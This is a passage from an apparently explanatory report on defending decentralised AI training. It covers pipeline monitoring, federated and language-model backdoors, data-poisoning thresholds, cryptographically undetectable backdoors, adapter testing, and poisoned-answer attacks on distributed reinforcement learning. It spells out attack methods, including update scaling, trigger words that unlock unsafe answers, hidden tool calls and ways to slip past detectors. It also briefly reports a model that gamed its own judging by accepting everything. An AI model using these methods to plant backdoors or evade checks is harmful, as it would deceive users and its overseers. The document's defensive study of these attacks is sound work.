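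Robust aggregation can't check most of what contributors do in a run like Pluralis-8B, where each machine holds only a few layers. Machines that hold the same layers still average their weights, and a robust rule could protect that step. But each machine also sends its intermediate results straight to the next stage. One bad result can spoil every calculation after it, and honest machines in later stages may then appear to be at fault.

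In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis (2026) monitor these signals without repeating the work by placing trusted computers called verifiers between the stages. The verifiers can run on ordinary processors because they only compare numbers and don't run any layers.

For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations that one stage passes to the next. It updates the average at every step:

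new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × average over the current machines

The method also keeps a running average of the gradients that travel in the opposite direction, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It then compares each machine's signal with the running average in four ways, including the typical difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign.

The threshold for suspicion depends on how much honest signals have varied recently. Using the distances from the last 100 steps, the verifier flags a machine whose distance from the median exceeds a set multiple of the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It adjusts the multiple to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1%. Five violations lead to a ban, and a signal 100 times over the threshold leads to one immediately. After 100 clean steps, one violation is removed from the count. When one machine's signal is bad, the verifier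 tells the verifiers further along not to count it against the machines that received it.

Most of the experiments trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps on 128 machines, arranged as 16 stages with eight copies each. Two of the eight machines at each stage were malicious, and only a quarter of the attackers were active at once. When attackers sent zeros instead of activations, the final loss was 11.76 without protection and 3.81 with SENTINEL, compared with 3.82 in a run without attackers. SENTINEL removed the attackers after an average of 6.5 steps.

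Past signals were essential here too. When the verifiers compared machines only with the current step's average, 23% of the machines they flagged were malicious, and the final loss was 6.25. When they used the running average, they flagged every attacker and no honest machines, and the final loss was 3.83.

Dolatabadi and colleagues measure detection with an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged machines that were malicious with the share of malicious machines that were flagged. They report scores generally above 90%, but with wide variation. When three of the eight machines at each stage mixed different attacks, F1 was 87% to 90%. For the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 176 machines, F1 was 79.6% because SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers. The model's loss was still within 0.05 of that of a run without attackers.

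SENTINEL never caught attackers who reversed the sign of their gradients, or of a random 1% to 30% of the numbers in them (F1 was zero). This is probably because honest gradients vary around zero, so reversing their signs makes little difference to any of the four comparisons. These attacks raised the final loss from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99, which is far less damage than sending zeros did. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks that escape detection do little harm, but at a loss of 3.99 the model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 16% lower than at 3.82.

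The method also requires the organisers to run the verifiers and honest machines to handle the first and last stages. Every machine must be honest during a warm-up at the start of training, which took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the experiments. These conditions would suit a run like Pluralis-8B, which already depended on the company's own machines, better than one without a central organiser.

Malicious machines must also make up less than half of every stage, which is harder to ensure than an honest majority overall. The experiments placed exactly two or three attackers in each group of eight. If a network instead assigned 128 machines to 16 stages at random and a quarter were malicious, at least one stage would lack an honest majority more than 80% of the time. With about 60 machines per stage, or 960 in total, the paper's formula gives 99% confidence that every stage has an honest majority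 at the same malicious share.

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that, if these conditions hold, training settles close to a point where the loss stops improving, and that a lower detection threshold brings it closer. The proof assumes a fixed threshold, whereas the real system keeps adjusting it. It also guarantees only convergence, and a model can converge with a backdoor in it. The paper says SENTINEL doesn't address backdoors.

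## Hidden triggers and the tests that look for them

Dave's update lowers the average loss and looks much like everyone else's, so a validator has to test for the backdoor itself, without knowing the trigger or its effect. Researchers have worked on this problem since 2018, first with image classifiers and phone keyboards and more recently with language models.

### One participant among thousands

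*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) shows how to plant a backdoor by changing the weights a participant sends back. Earlier attackers had only poisoned training data, which gave them much less control.

The attack, called model replacement, exploits plain averaging of updates. The attacker trains its own copy of the model until the backdoor works, then multiplies the whole update by the number of participants in the round. If a round has 20 participants and the attacker wants one weight to move by 0.03, it sends 0.60. Near the end of training, the other 19 updates are close to zero, so the average is about 0.03 and the shared model becomes the attacker's model.

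One attacker in a single round could make the backdoor work every time. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight attackers were enough to make it work half the time, while it took 400 attackers who only poisoned their data. Eight in 80,000 is 0.01%, and in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests, that share of attackers did little harm to overall accuracy.

Ordinary inputs can trigger these backdoors without a secret phrase, so a user can set one off unknowingly. For example, an image classifier might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird, or a word predictor might finish a certain sentence with the attacker's word. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Without a backdoor, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards.

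The researchers also trained the malicious model to look normal by adding a penalty for anything an anomaly detector would flag. It then got past detectors that compare the direction of each submitted model with the direction of the shared model. Krum, which keeps only one of the submitted updates, made the attack stronger because it sometimes kept the attacker's. Limiting each participant's influence and adding random noise weakened the backdoor, but also made the model less accurate.

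### Triggers that honest data rarely contain

Clipping large updates and adding a little noise stopped most model replacement. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded with a backdoor that doesn't need a large update. They chose rare inputs but avoided wholly unfamiliar ones, because those are easier to detect. For example, they taught a classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Its standard training set contained no pictures of that airline's planes.

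The attack works better when the pictures are rare, because other participants' training doesn't correct the mistake. When honest participants held half of the Southwest pictures, correctly labeled, the attack became weaker but still worked fairly well. Attackers needed to make up only 0.5% to 1% of the participants when nobody else had such pictures.

Attackers who kept their updates within the clipping limit got past all five defences in the tests, including norm clipping, Krum and Multi-Krum. Attackers who only poisoned their training data usually failed against Krum and Multi-Krum in the image task, because training on the odd pictures moved their weights too far.

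The same filters also rejected updates from honest participants. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest pictures to ten honest participants, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. Multi-Krum selected their updates only when several of them were in the same round. In another test, an honest participant had 588 extra pictures of planes from WOW, another airline. Krum kept the backdoor out, but it also rejected this participant's updates, and the model did badly on WOW planes.

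Wang and colleagues also proved that a complete search for backdoors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They assume that the validator has a function that gives the right answer to every input and wants to know whether the network ever disagrees with it.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a given formula. The network outputs zero for every combination except those that satisfy the formula, so a method that could always find where such a network's output differs from zero could solve every such puzzle. With 40 variables there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and perhaps only one satisfies the formula.

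NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so many real networks may be easier to check. But a real validator is worse off than the one in the proof, because it has no function that gives the right answer to every prompt. Searches that follow the model's gradients towards a trigger can also fail. Wang and colleagues construct networks whose output is flat outside a tiny region, so the gradient there doesn't help locate the backdoor.

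### An attacker with a quarter of the layers

In a run like Pluralis-8B, no contributor holds the whole model. Ersoy and colleagues tested whether an attacker could still plant a backdoor. They divided a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker the second. The attacker handled only the intermediate numbers passing through that stage and never saw the text or the model's answers.

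The other participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance. The attacker wanted it to answer unsafe requests, such as requests for help making malware, whenever they ended with the trigger word SUDO. The loss on held-out finance conversations was almost the same as in a run without an attacker, but the model answered 94% of unsafe prompts when the trigger was present.

Part of this was due to ordinary fine-tuning on the finance data, which had already weakened the model's safeguards. Without any attack, the model answered about 20% of unsafe prompts. Ersoy and colleagues then trained the backdoored model to refuse such prompts, but the trigger still worked on more than 60% of them.

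The experiment covered one small model and no defences. The attacker knew exactly which layers it would be given and had the only copy of its stage. Pluralis-8B averaged several copies of each stage, which would dilute one attacker's change. But the experiment shows that neither the loss nor a final round of safety training is a reliable way to find or remove this kind of backdoor.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

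Alice plants her backdoor through data. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this. They made up 0.007% of the smallest training set, which had 6 billion tokens, and 0.00016% of the largest, which had 260 billion. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some fixed percentage of the text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share.

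*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that 100 documents were generally too few to implant the backdoor, which only made the model write gibberish. The result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a more complicated behavior, such as stealing data.

More complicated behaviour may well need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors that make an AI agent secretly call a software tool. In 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. It became common at about 1,000. Adding more clean data gave no protection.

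Clean data can help the attacker, because a model has to train on prompts without the trigger to learn to behave normally on them. In tests by Seddik and colleagues, a small Llama model trained on a batch with 10% poisoned examples refused 56% of requests with the trigger and 8% of those without it. When 75% of the batch was poisoned, it refused 89% with the trigger and 80% without it, which a tester would notice immediately.

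*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which poisoned examples were meant to make an 8-billion-parameter model answer in German whenever the user's name was Michael. When trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never answered in German. It began to do so, but only for Michael, once the training data also included clean examples with other names. In a training set of 30,000 examples, the backdoor worked best when 30% were poisoned, with German answers to 58.7% of Michael's prompts. It didn't work at all when every example was poisoned.

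A validator that tests a contributor's poisoned data by itself could therefore conclude that it is harmless. Testing updates separately might also miss a backdoor. If Alice trains on her poisoned documents and the network averages her update with clean ones, the backdoor might appear only in the combined model. This is an inference, because the experiment mixed examples within one training run and did not average updates. Still, it is a good reason to test both each update before averaging and the shared model after each round.

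An attacker can poison the network's data without joining the network. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a malicious comment on a public web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set. To place 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to comment on about 192,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). The paper describes this as feasible with automated commenting.

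### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

A backdoor can be impossible to find even with unlimited access to the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants instructions on which digits of the loan amount to change so that the model approves them. The paper proves that two kinds of backdoor can be hidden from the bank.

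| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| What the examiner may see | The model's answers to any inputs it tries | All the weights and training data |
| What the examiner can't do | Find any input where the backdoor changes the answer | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
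| Effect of seeing one triggered input | No help in making another | Reveals the key to all of them |

The signature backdoor uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker changes the model's decision. Finding such an input by trial and error would mean forging a signature.

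This requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography depends on the same assumption. An examiner who can read the weights might notice the signature checker, but still couldn't produce an input that sets it off.

A random-feature backdoor is hidden even from someone who reads every weight. It applies to networks whose hidden layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company draws those numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern, then trains the rest of the network honestly on the bank's data. For networks that apply a cosine in the hidden layer, telling these numbers from truly random ones would be as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which much of modern cryptography relies. For ReLU networks, the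 proof relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

The company follows the agreed procedure and uses the agreed data, so its work would pass a replay or a proof of training. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the bank must also check where the random numbers came from, or supply them itself. An open network can do this fairly easily because its contributors start each round from the same shared weights.

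Neither result shows whether Dave could hide a backdoor in a large language model from someone who reads the weights. Language models have many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the random-feature backdoor a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. They prove that any network can be rewritten so that further training doesn't change it. That would protect a backdoor in a finished model, but in a shared training run everyone would notice that the model had stopped learning.

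Backdoors planted only through poisoned data are harder to hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers that follow a rule, such as a writing style, so that blocking one trigger doesn't stop the next. The attacker labels some examples according to the rule, and the model learns the rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

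Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the text, the attacker could plant it and the defender could reconstruct it. When learning the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The argument applies to attacks like Alice's, as long as the model learns the rule only from the labels of her examples. It doesn't apply to Dave's attack, because he changes the weights directly. The defender also needs examples already labelled by whether they contain the trigger, and has none before someone discovers the backdoor. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some triggers and want to block the rest.

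### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a user might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs.

The user can avoid relying on the model's answer to an input that the attacker may have chosen. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, and the attacker has made the model answer 0 for the input 7. The user picks a random number, say 52, and runs the model on 59 and on 52. The model answers 177 and 156, and the difference, 21, is the right answer for 7. The attacker can't prepare for this without knowing the random number.

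If the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, both answers are right at least 90% of the time. The user can repeat the calculation with other random numbers and take the most common result. If the model has no backdoor, the procedure does no harm.

This works only because the user knows how the right answers to different inputs are related. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works for tasks whose right answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The user also needs some knowledge of which inputs are typical, because the random inputs have to resemble ones on which the model is accurate. The user doesn't need to see the model's weights, and the only assumptions about the model are ones the user can check.

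For yes-or-no functions, the method produces a complete clean model. For linear and polynomial functions, it corrects one answer at a time, which takes less computing. The method can't yet clean a language model, because no comparable formula connects the right answer to one request for legal advice with the right answers to other, random requests.

The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors suggests another way to neutralise them, which is to run the model on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and average the answers. This works if the attacker can make only small changes to the input and the user knows how small. The 2024 paper points out that an attacker who controls training can defeat this defence by corrupting the answers to all nearby inputs too.

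### How neighbours can test an adapter

Most practical defences try to detect bad updates before they reach the shared model. FLAME, a 2022 filter for federated learning, compares each update with all the others in the round. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) introduced AlignIns, which measures how closely each update's direction matches the shared model's and how often the signs of the update's largest numbers agree with the majority. Its developers reported that it did better than earlier defences against several advanced attacks.

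Both were designed for a central server that receives every update. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, published in September 2026, considers organisations that have no such server. Each one sends its adapter to a few neighbours and averages the adapters it receives with its own. If one neighbour's adapter has a backdoor, the receiver absorbs some of it and passes it on in the next round.

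The paper presents a defence called CHORUS, which tests how an adapter behaves when given prompts. It looks for backdoors that make the model refuse any request containing a trigger. In each round, an organisation does the following with every adapter it receives:

1. It gives the adapter 30 prompts, each with three example questions and answers. One of the examples contains an odd word, such as "Placid", and its answer is a refusal. The prompt ends with a new question that also contains "Placid". The organisation records how often the adapter refuses to answer.
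2. It exchanges this score with the other organisations that received the same adapter. They all reject the adapter if more than half of them recorded refusals on over 25% of their prompts.
3. It repeats the exercise with a helpful answer in place of the example refusal. Any refusal must now come from the adapter itself, so the organisation collects phrases that keep recurring and shares them with the other receivers.
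4. It tests whether the adapter has memorised any of these phrases, and rejects it if so.

The probe with the odd word works even though the organisation doesn't know the attacker's trigger. A backdoored adapter has already learned to link a word to a refusal, and it copies such a link from an example much more readily than a clean adapter does. In one test that used "the" as the odd word, the backdoored adapter still refused 60% of the time, compared with 7% for a clean adapter.

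The memory test measures how much an example changes the adapter's behaviour. The organisation calculates the average log-probability per token that the adapter gives to a suspected phrase, first with the phrase shown as an example answer and then without it:

movability = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it

An adapter that has never learned the phrase becomes much more likely to produce it after seeing an example. One that has memorised the phrase barely changes, because it was already likely to produce it. The organisation then compares the adapter with its own:

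ratio = movability of the received adapter ÷ movability of its own adapter

In one case, the receivers' own adapters had a movability of about 1.07, so the example made each token of the refusal nearly three times as likely. The attacker's adapter had a movability of about −0.08, so its ratio to the receivers' value was −0.07. CHORUS rejects anything with a ratio below 0.1. Before this comparison, it discards phrases such as "Here is a", which are already likely under every adapter.

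Each test makes up for a weakness in the other. The probe works from the first round but gets weaker as the attacker keeps training, with average refusals falling from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24. The memory test needs a few rounds to collect phrases. In the main experiment, each test alone caught 90% to 92% of the attacker's adapters, and the two together caught all of them. An organisation stops using a neighbour's adapters after two rejections in a row, and may later exclude that neighbour. It retests excluded neighbours every ten rounds in case it was wrong.

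### What CHORUS achieved

The experiments used 16 simulated organisations with three neighbours each, two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and two sets of instructions. One malicious organisation trained its adapter to refuse requests containing the word BadMagic. Without a defence, the trigger worked on the attacker's neighbours 48% to 63% of the time on average. With CHORUS, it worked at most 2.2% of the time, which is about how often a clean model refuses such requests.

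| | No defence | AlignIns | CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on the attacker's neighbours | 48% to 63% | 0.2% to 23% | 0% to 2.2% |
| Attacker's adapters rejected | None | 75% to 97% | 100% |
| Honest adapters rejected | None | 34% to 37% | 0.1% to 4.7% |

AlignIns kept attack success below 1.2% in three of the four combinations of model and data. In the fourth, it failed completely in one of three runs, which raised the average attack success to 23%. The larger problem is that it rejected over a third of the honest adapters.

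AlignIns treats an update as unusual and rejects it if its score is more than one standard deviation from the median. Suppose the updates from three honest neighbours score 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60. The standard deviation is about 0.04 and the highest score is 0.08 above the median, so AlignIns rejects an honest neighbour's update. With this limit, it rejects at least one update in almost every round, whether or not there is an attacker.

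The comparison wasn't entirely fair to AlignIns, because CHORUS had to adapt it to organisations that each see only a few updates. But even when AlignIns could compare signs across all 16 adapters, it rejected about half of the honest ones in the first round and more in later rounds.

CHORUS sends only about 400 extra bytes with each adapter, but the tests require the organisations to generate a lot of text. A training run took three to four times as long as one without a defence.

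### Which attackers CHORUS has faced

CHORUS needs more than half of every organisation's neighbours to be honest, or attackers can outvote the rest. If an organisation has three neighbours, at most one can be malicious. If a quarter of all participants were malicious and the connections were random, about one in six organisations would have at least two malicious neighbours. A Sybil attack could increase that share in an open network. The experiments with two and three attackers placed them so that no honest organisation had more than one malicious neighbour.

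The team also tested an attacker that averaged in the adapters it received to look more like an honest participant, and CHORUS caught it every time. A more sophisticated attacker knew which odd words its neighbours would use and trained its adapter to respond normally to them. By round 15, its three receivers recorded refusal rates of 0%, 7% and 17%, so the probe alone would have let it back in, but the memory test still rejected it. This attacker trained only against the probe, so it's unclear how well CHORUS would work against one that also trained against the memory test.

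That test may have little room for error. Across the experiments with one to three attackers, the highest ratio for a malicious adapter was 0.024 and the lowest for an honest one was 0.110. The threshold of 0.1 is just below the lowest honest value, so different data could easily push some honest adapters under it.

CHORUS also looks only for refusals. If Dave's trigger makes the model write insecure code, his adapter may never produce a suspicious refusal, and the memory test would have no phrase to examine. No one has tried CHORUS on pretraining updates, like those for Covenant-72B, either. A model still in pretraining may not follow instructions well enough to refuse anything.

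CHORUS tested a 2026 detector that reconstructs a trigger from fragments of it that appear in a backdoored model's ordinary output. CHORUS trained an adapter whose backdoor worked every time, but the trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of output. Another 2026 detector classifies adapters by the pattern of their weights, after training on adapters already labelled clean or backdoored. It detected the attacker that ignored its neighbours' adapters, but in 22 attempts it never detected the one that averaged them into its own, although that backdoor also worked every time. The detector had apparently learned to recognise adapters that hadn't been averaged.

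*SilentCall* tested a series of detectors for hidden tool calls. Across 10,007 cases, the detectors caught every planted one and raised false alarms on 1.73% of the others. They added about half a second to each call.

### What it means when a test finds nothing

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted. CHORUS made the right decision about the attacker's adapters all 864 times across its four main settings. Many of these were repeated decisions about the same attacker, so they can't be treated as 864 independent trials, which would have given 95% confidence that CHORUS misses fewer than 0.4% of such backdoors. They also all involved the same trigger word and a refusal, so the result provides very little evidence about other kinds of backdoors.

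*MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger instead of a word. Two of the tested models responded to the trigger 100% of the time. On a third, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to work about 91% of the time. A validator who tests individual words could miss this backdoor, because the attacker can use any text of the right length.

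Suppose one update in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test rejects 4.7% of honest updates. If the test catches 90% of the backdoors, about one in 9,500 of the updates that pass will have one. If the attacker uses a kind of backdoor that the test can't detect, the figure is about one in 950. That is slightly higher than the share before testing, because the test has removed only honest updates, so passing it is no evidence that an update is safe.

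The validator can't tell which of these situations it is in from its own results, even those on backdoors it planted itself. It can report that it tried certain triggers, looked for certain behaviour and found none, but this doesn't show that the model has no backdoor.

Even a test that uses the right trigger can miss a backdoor that works only occasionally. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports success both for a single attempt and for up to 32 attempts at the same task. If a trigger works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, a tester who tries it once will see nothing unusual 95% of the time, while an attacker who tries it 32 times has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once.

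## Contributing answers in place of updates

A network doesn't have to judge strangers' updates if it accepts none. Strangers instead answer assigned problems, a program scores the answers, and machines the organisers trust use the scored answers to calculate the change to the weights. Dave then can't change the weights directly, and the validator only has to check answers.

### Training on scored answers

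This arrangement suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earns a high reward. A program can set the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or running unit tests, usually giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several answers to the same problem and scores each one against the others:

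score = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose three of 12 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all 12 answers are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group.

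Contributors need to send only text, which takes up kilobytes, whereas an update to Covenant-72B took up 2 gigabytes. They also only have to run the model, which takes less memory than training it, so an ordinary graphics card may be enough.

### Who did what in INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used this method in May 2025 to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Anyone could contribute a computer to generate answers, but the company ran the validators and the training cluster itself.

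Each round needed 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems. The problems came from a set of 285,000, mostly in mathematics, including 26,000 in Python programming. Contributors first downloaded the current weights (62 gigabytes) from the company's relay servers, which took 14 minutes on average. They then generated answers and uploaded them for checking. The training cluster used the accepted answers to update the model, which took about 22 minutes.

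Contributors generated answers with weights that were at least two steps old, so they didn't have to wait for each update to finish. Tests on a smaller model had shown no harm from delays of up to four steps. Generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so contributors did roughly four-fifths of the computation.

The reward also depended on how closely the model kept to the number of thinking tokens set in the prompt. It fell by 0.0003 for every token above or below that number, so a correct answer that used 1,000 thinking tokens too many earned 0.7 instead of 1.

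### Computation, sampling and sanity checks

Validators checked a random selection of the uploaded files, usually within a minute. The computation check used TOPLOC fingerprints to confirm that the activations came from the right weights.

TOPLOC has a loophole that lets a contributor use a smaller model than the agreed one. The sampling checks addressed this by measuring how likely each token was under the agreed model. Most tokens generated by the agreed model have probabilities near 1, while text from a smaller model also produces a second cluster near 0.

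Contributors could also save work by stopping early, so an answer had to either reach the maximum length or end with the model's end-of-text token at a point where that token had a probability above 0.1.

The sanity checks covered the choice of problems, the format of the files and the range of the reported values. A contributor who could choose its own problems might pick easy ones or reuse old answers, so the software chose them using a seed:

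seed = contributor's address × step number + number of files already submitted for that step

The validator could repeat this calculation to confirm that the contributor had answered the right problems. If a file failed any check, the company penalised the contributor and removed it from the run.

The checks on the rewards seem weaker. Contributors' machines ran the code the model wrote and reported the rewards. Jaghouar and colleagues mention only a check that the reported values fell within set limits. A contributor could report a reward of 1 for a wrong answer and still pass that check. A trusted machine could easily catch this by scoring the answer again.

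The training produced modest gains. The starting model, QwQ-32B, had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding test. The model did not learn to keep to the requested length in the two weeks of experiments.

Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the services used to find contributors and assign their work were also centralised. They planned to replace these with a peer-to-peer system.

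### What Prime Intellect ran next

In July 2025, contributors generated four million answers in three days using 1,253 graphics chips, according to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025). Some of the models were too large for one machine, so each machine in a group ran one stage of the model. If a group's answer failed, the validator replayed the stages to find the first faulty machine. A new version of TOPLOC also checked the random choice of tokens, much as DiFR does.

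Checking an answer typically took one twenty-fifth as much work as generating it. Prime Intellect penalised contributors 37 times over the four million answers and counts these penalties as false alarms, a rate of 0.000925%. That is far below the 0.45% limit in Lin and Zhang's example of a market for answers. However, the company doesn't report how many dishonest answers the checks missed.

The July run produced a dataset but did not train a model. The company said it would use the data for its next distributed training run, but its next large model, released in November 2025, was trained on a single cluster. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* describes training this 106-billion-parameter model on 512 Nvidia H200 chips over two months, and doesn't mention outside computers. By July 2026 the company was running a cloud platform for customising models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect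 raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026).

Outsiders can still contribute to the company's Environments Hub, a public collection of tasks and the programs that score them. People can read a scoring program but not an update. However, a bad scoring program could do more damage than a bad answer, because it would reward the same mistake on every machine that used it.

### Correct answers that teach something else

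A reward program usually checks the final result and ignores most of the reasoning. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that an attacker can use this reasoning to change what a model learns.

In most of the experiments, four participants each trained a copy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and one of the four was malicious. They exchanged 12 answers to each of 32 problems per round. Every participant scored all the answers and updated its own copy.

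In the simplest attack, the malicious participant added the phrase "All hail to the thief" to the start of its reasoning and then solved the problem correctly. In another attack, it wrote that 2 and 2 make 5. For example, it said two items at $2 each cost $5 but added $4 to the bill, so the total was still right.

In a third attack, on programming tasks, the malicious participant's code imported a library for basic arithmetic. The library could work properly during training, and its owner could add harmful code after people had started using the model. The fourth attack was meant to make the model waste computing time. The attacker used the model being trained to generate 80 answers to each question and submitted the longest of those that earned the highest reward.

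| Attack | Effect on the honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | In nearly 100% of answers within about 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| False arithmetic | Success rate of about 90% | Didn't stop it | Worked only after about 50 rounds |
| Attacker's code library | In over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Overlong answers | Answers more than doubled in length | Didn't stop it | Didn't stop it |

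These attacks work because GRPO gives each answer a single score, which applies to all its tokens. If a correct answer with an inserted phrase scores 1.73, training reinforces the phrase along with the useful reasoning.

Blagoev and colleagues also worked out how many poisoned answers an attacker should submit. Suppose a share x of the answers in a group are poisoned but correct, and all the others are wrong. The average reward is x and the standard deviation is √(x(1 − x)). The total push from the poisoned answers is their share multiplied by their score:

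x × (1 − x) ÷ √(x(1 − x)) = √(x(1 − x))

The push is largest when half of the answers are poisoned, and it is still 80% as large when only a fifth are. An attacker who supplies every answer in a group therefore does best by making half of them nonsense, so that the poisoned ones look better by comparison. As honest participants get more answers right, the poisoned ones stand out less and the attack weakens.

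An attack's effect also depends on how the network divides the work. If all participants answer the same problems, a small share of attackers has little effect because most answers in every group are honest. If each participant answers its own problems, an attacker supplies every answer in its groups. In that setup, the arithmetic attack remained almost as effective when Blagoev and colleagues reduced the attackers' share. The attack required the attacker to pick problems that involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2. INTELLECT-2 assigns problems to participants, which would prevent this, although an attacker could wait for a suitable one.

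Keeping the correct answers secret did little to weaken the two attacks it was tested against, because the attackers had the model solve each problem several times and used the most common result instead. A penalty for moving too far from the original model gave little protection and made honest training less effective.

### Two defences and the attack they miss

The first defence, the token check in the table, assumes that all participants have the same model. Each runs the answers it receives through its own copy and checks that every token was among the 50 most likely at that point. Honest participants choose only from those 50, so they always pass. The inserted phrase and the attacker's library fail because the model is very unlikely to write them. The false arithmetic passes because "5" is one of the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =".

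For the second defence, a separate 14-billion-parameter model checks each answer for anything wrong or irrelevant, and any answer it flags gets zero reward. In a separate test, the model accepted only 1.5% of the answers with false arithmetic and 3.8% of those with the inserted phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good honest answers.

The judge needed to write out its criticism before deciding. Without this step, it accepted 86% of the answers with the inserted phrase. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 96% of honest answers but also 37% of those with the phrase, often because it didn't mention the phrase in its criticism. When the model being trained served as its own judge, the check failed because the model learned to accept everything.

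Neither defence can stop the overlong answers, because they are correct and come from the agreed model. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each task. INTELLECT-2's length reward should also make this attack harder, since a correct answer 2,000 tokens over its target would score only 0.4.

They also argue that exact replay would be a perfect defence if all participants had the same model, used software such as RepOps and shared their random seeds. This works against overlong answers only if the network assigns the seeds. A contributor that chooses its own seeds can try 80 and submit the longest correct answer, which the replay will match exactly.

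Blagoev and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the defences. Such an attacker might, for example, add text to an answer to persuade the judge to accept it.

### Known models and unknown text

INTELLECT-2 and the token check both depend on knowing which model should have written an answer, but some systems accept text from any source. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) describes SAPO, a method from Gensyn in which participants share answers as plain text and train on them as if their own models had written them. Their models can differ, and each participant decides how many outside answers to use and how to choose them.

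Sharing answers instead of updates removes the need for a trusted trainer, because participants each update their own model. But the token check doesn't work here, because an unlikely phrase in an answer may only mean that a different model wrote it. To check where the answers came from, a participant would need a copy of every other participant's model. In SAPO's experiments, participants discarded answers that would teach the model nothing and chose randomly from the rest. A poisoned answer with a high score would pass this filter.

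Verifying the source limits an attacker mostly to things the model might say anyway, but it doesn't ensure that the model learns good reasoning. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) points out that even a perfect answer checker rewards a lucky guess. In its tests, two models with about 30 billion parameters sometimes reached a wrong answer when restarted from the first 90% of the reasoning behind a correct one. Even honest contributors can therefore submit answers that reinforce poor reasoning.

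### When harmless-looking data pass on a trait

A network could also collect text from strangers for ordinary training, without rewards. A validator might try to catch poisoned data by reading it, but some traits can pass to a model through text that never mentions them.

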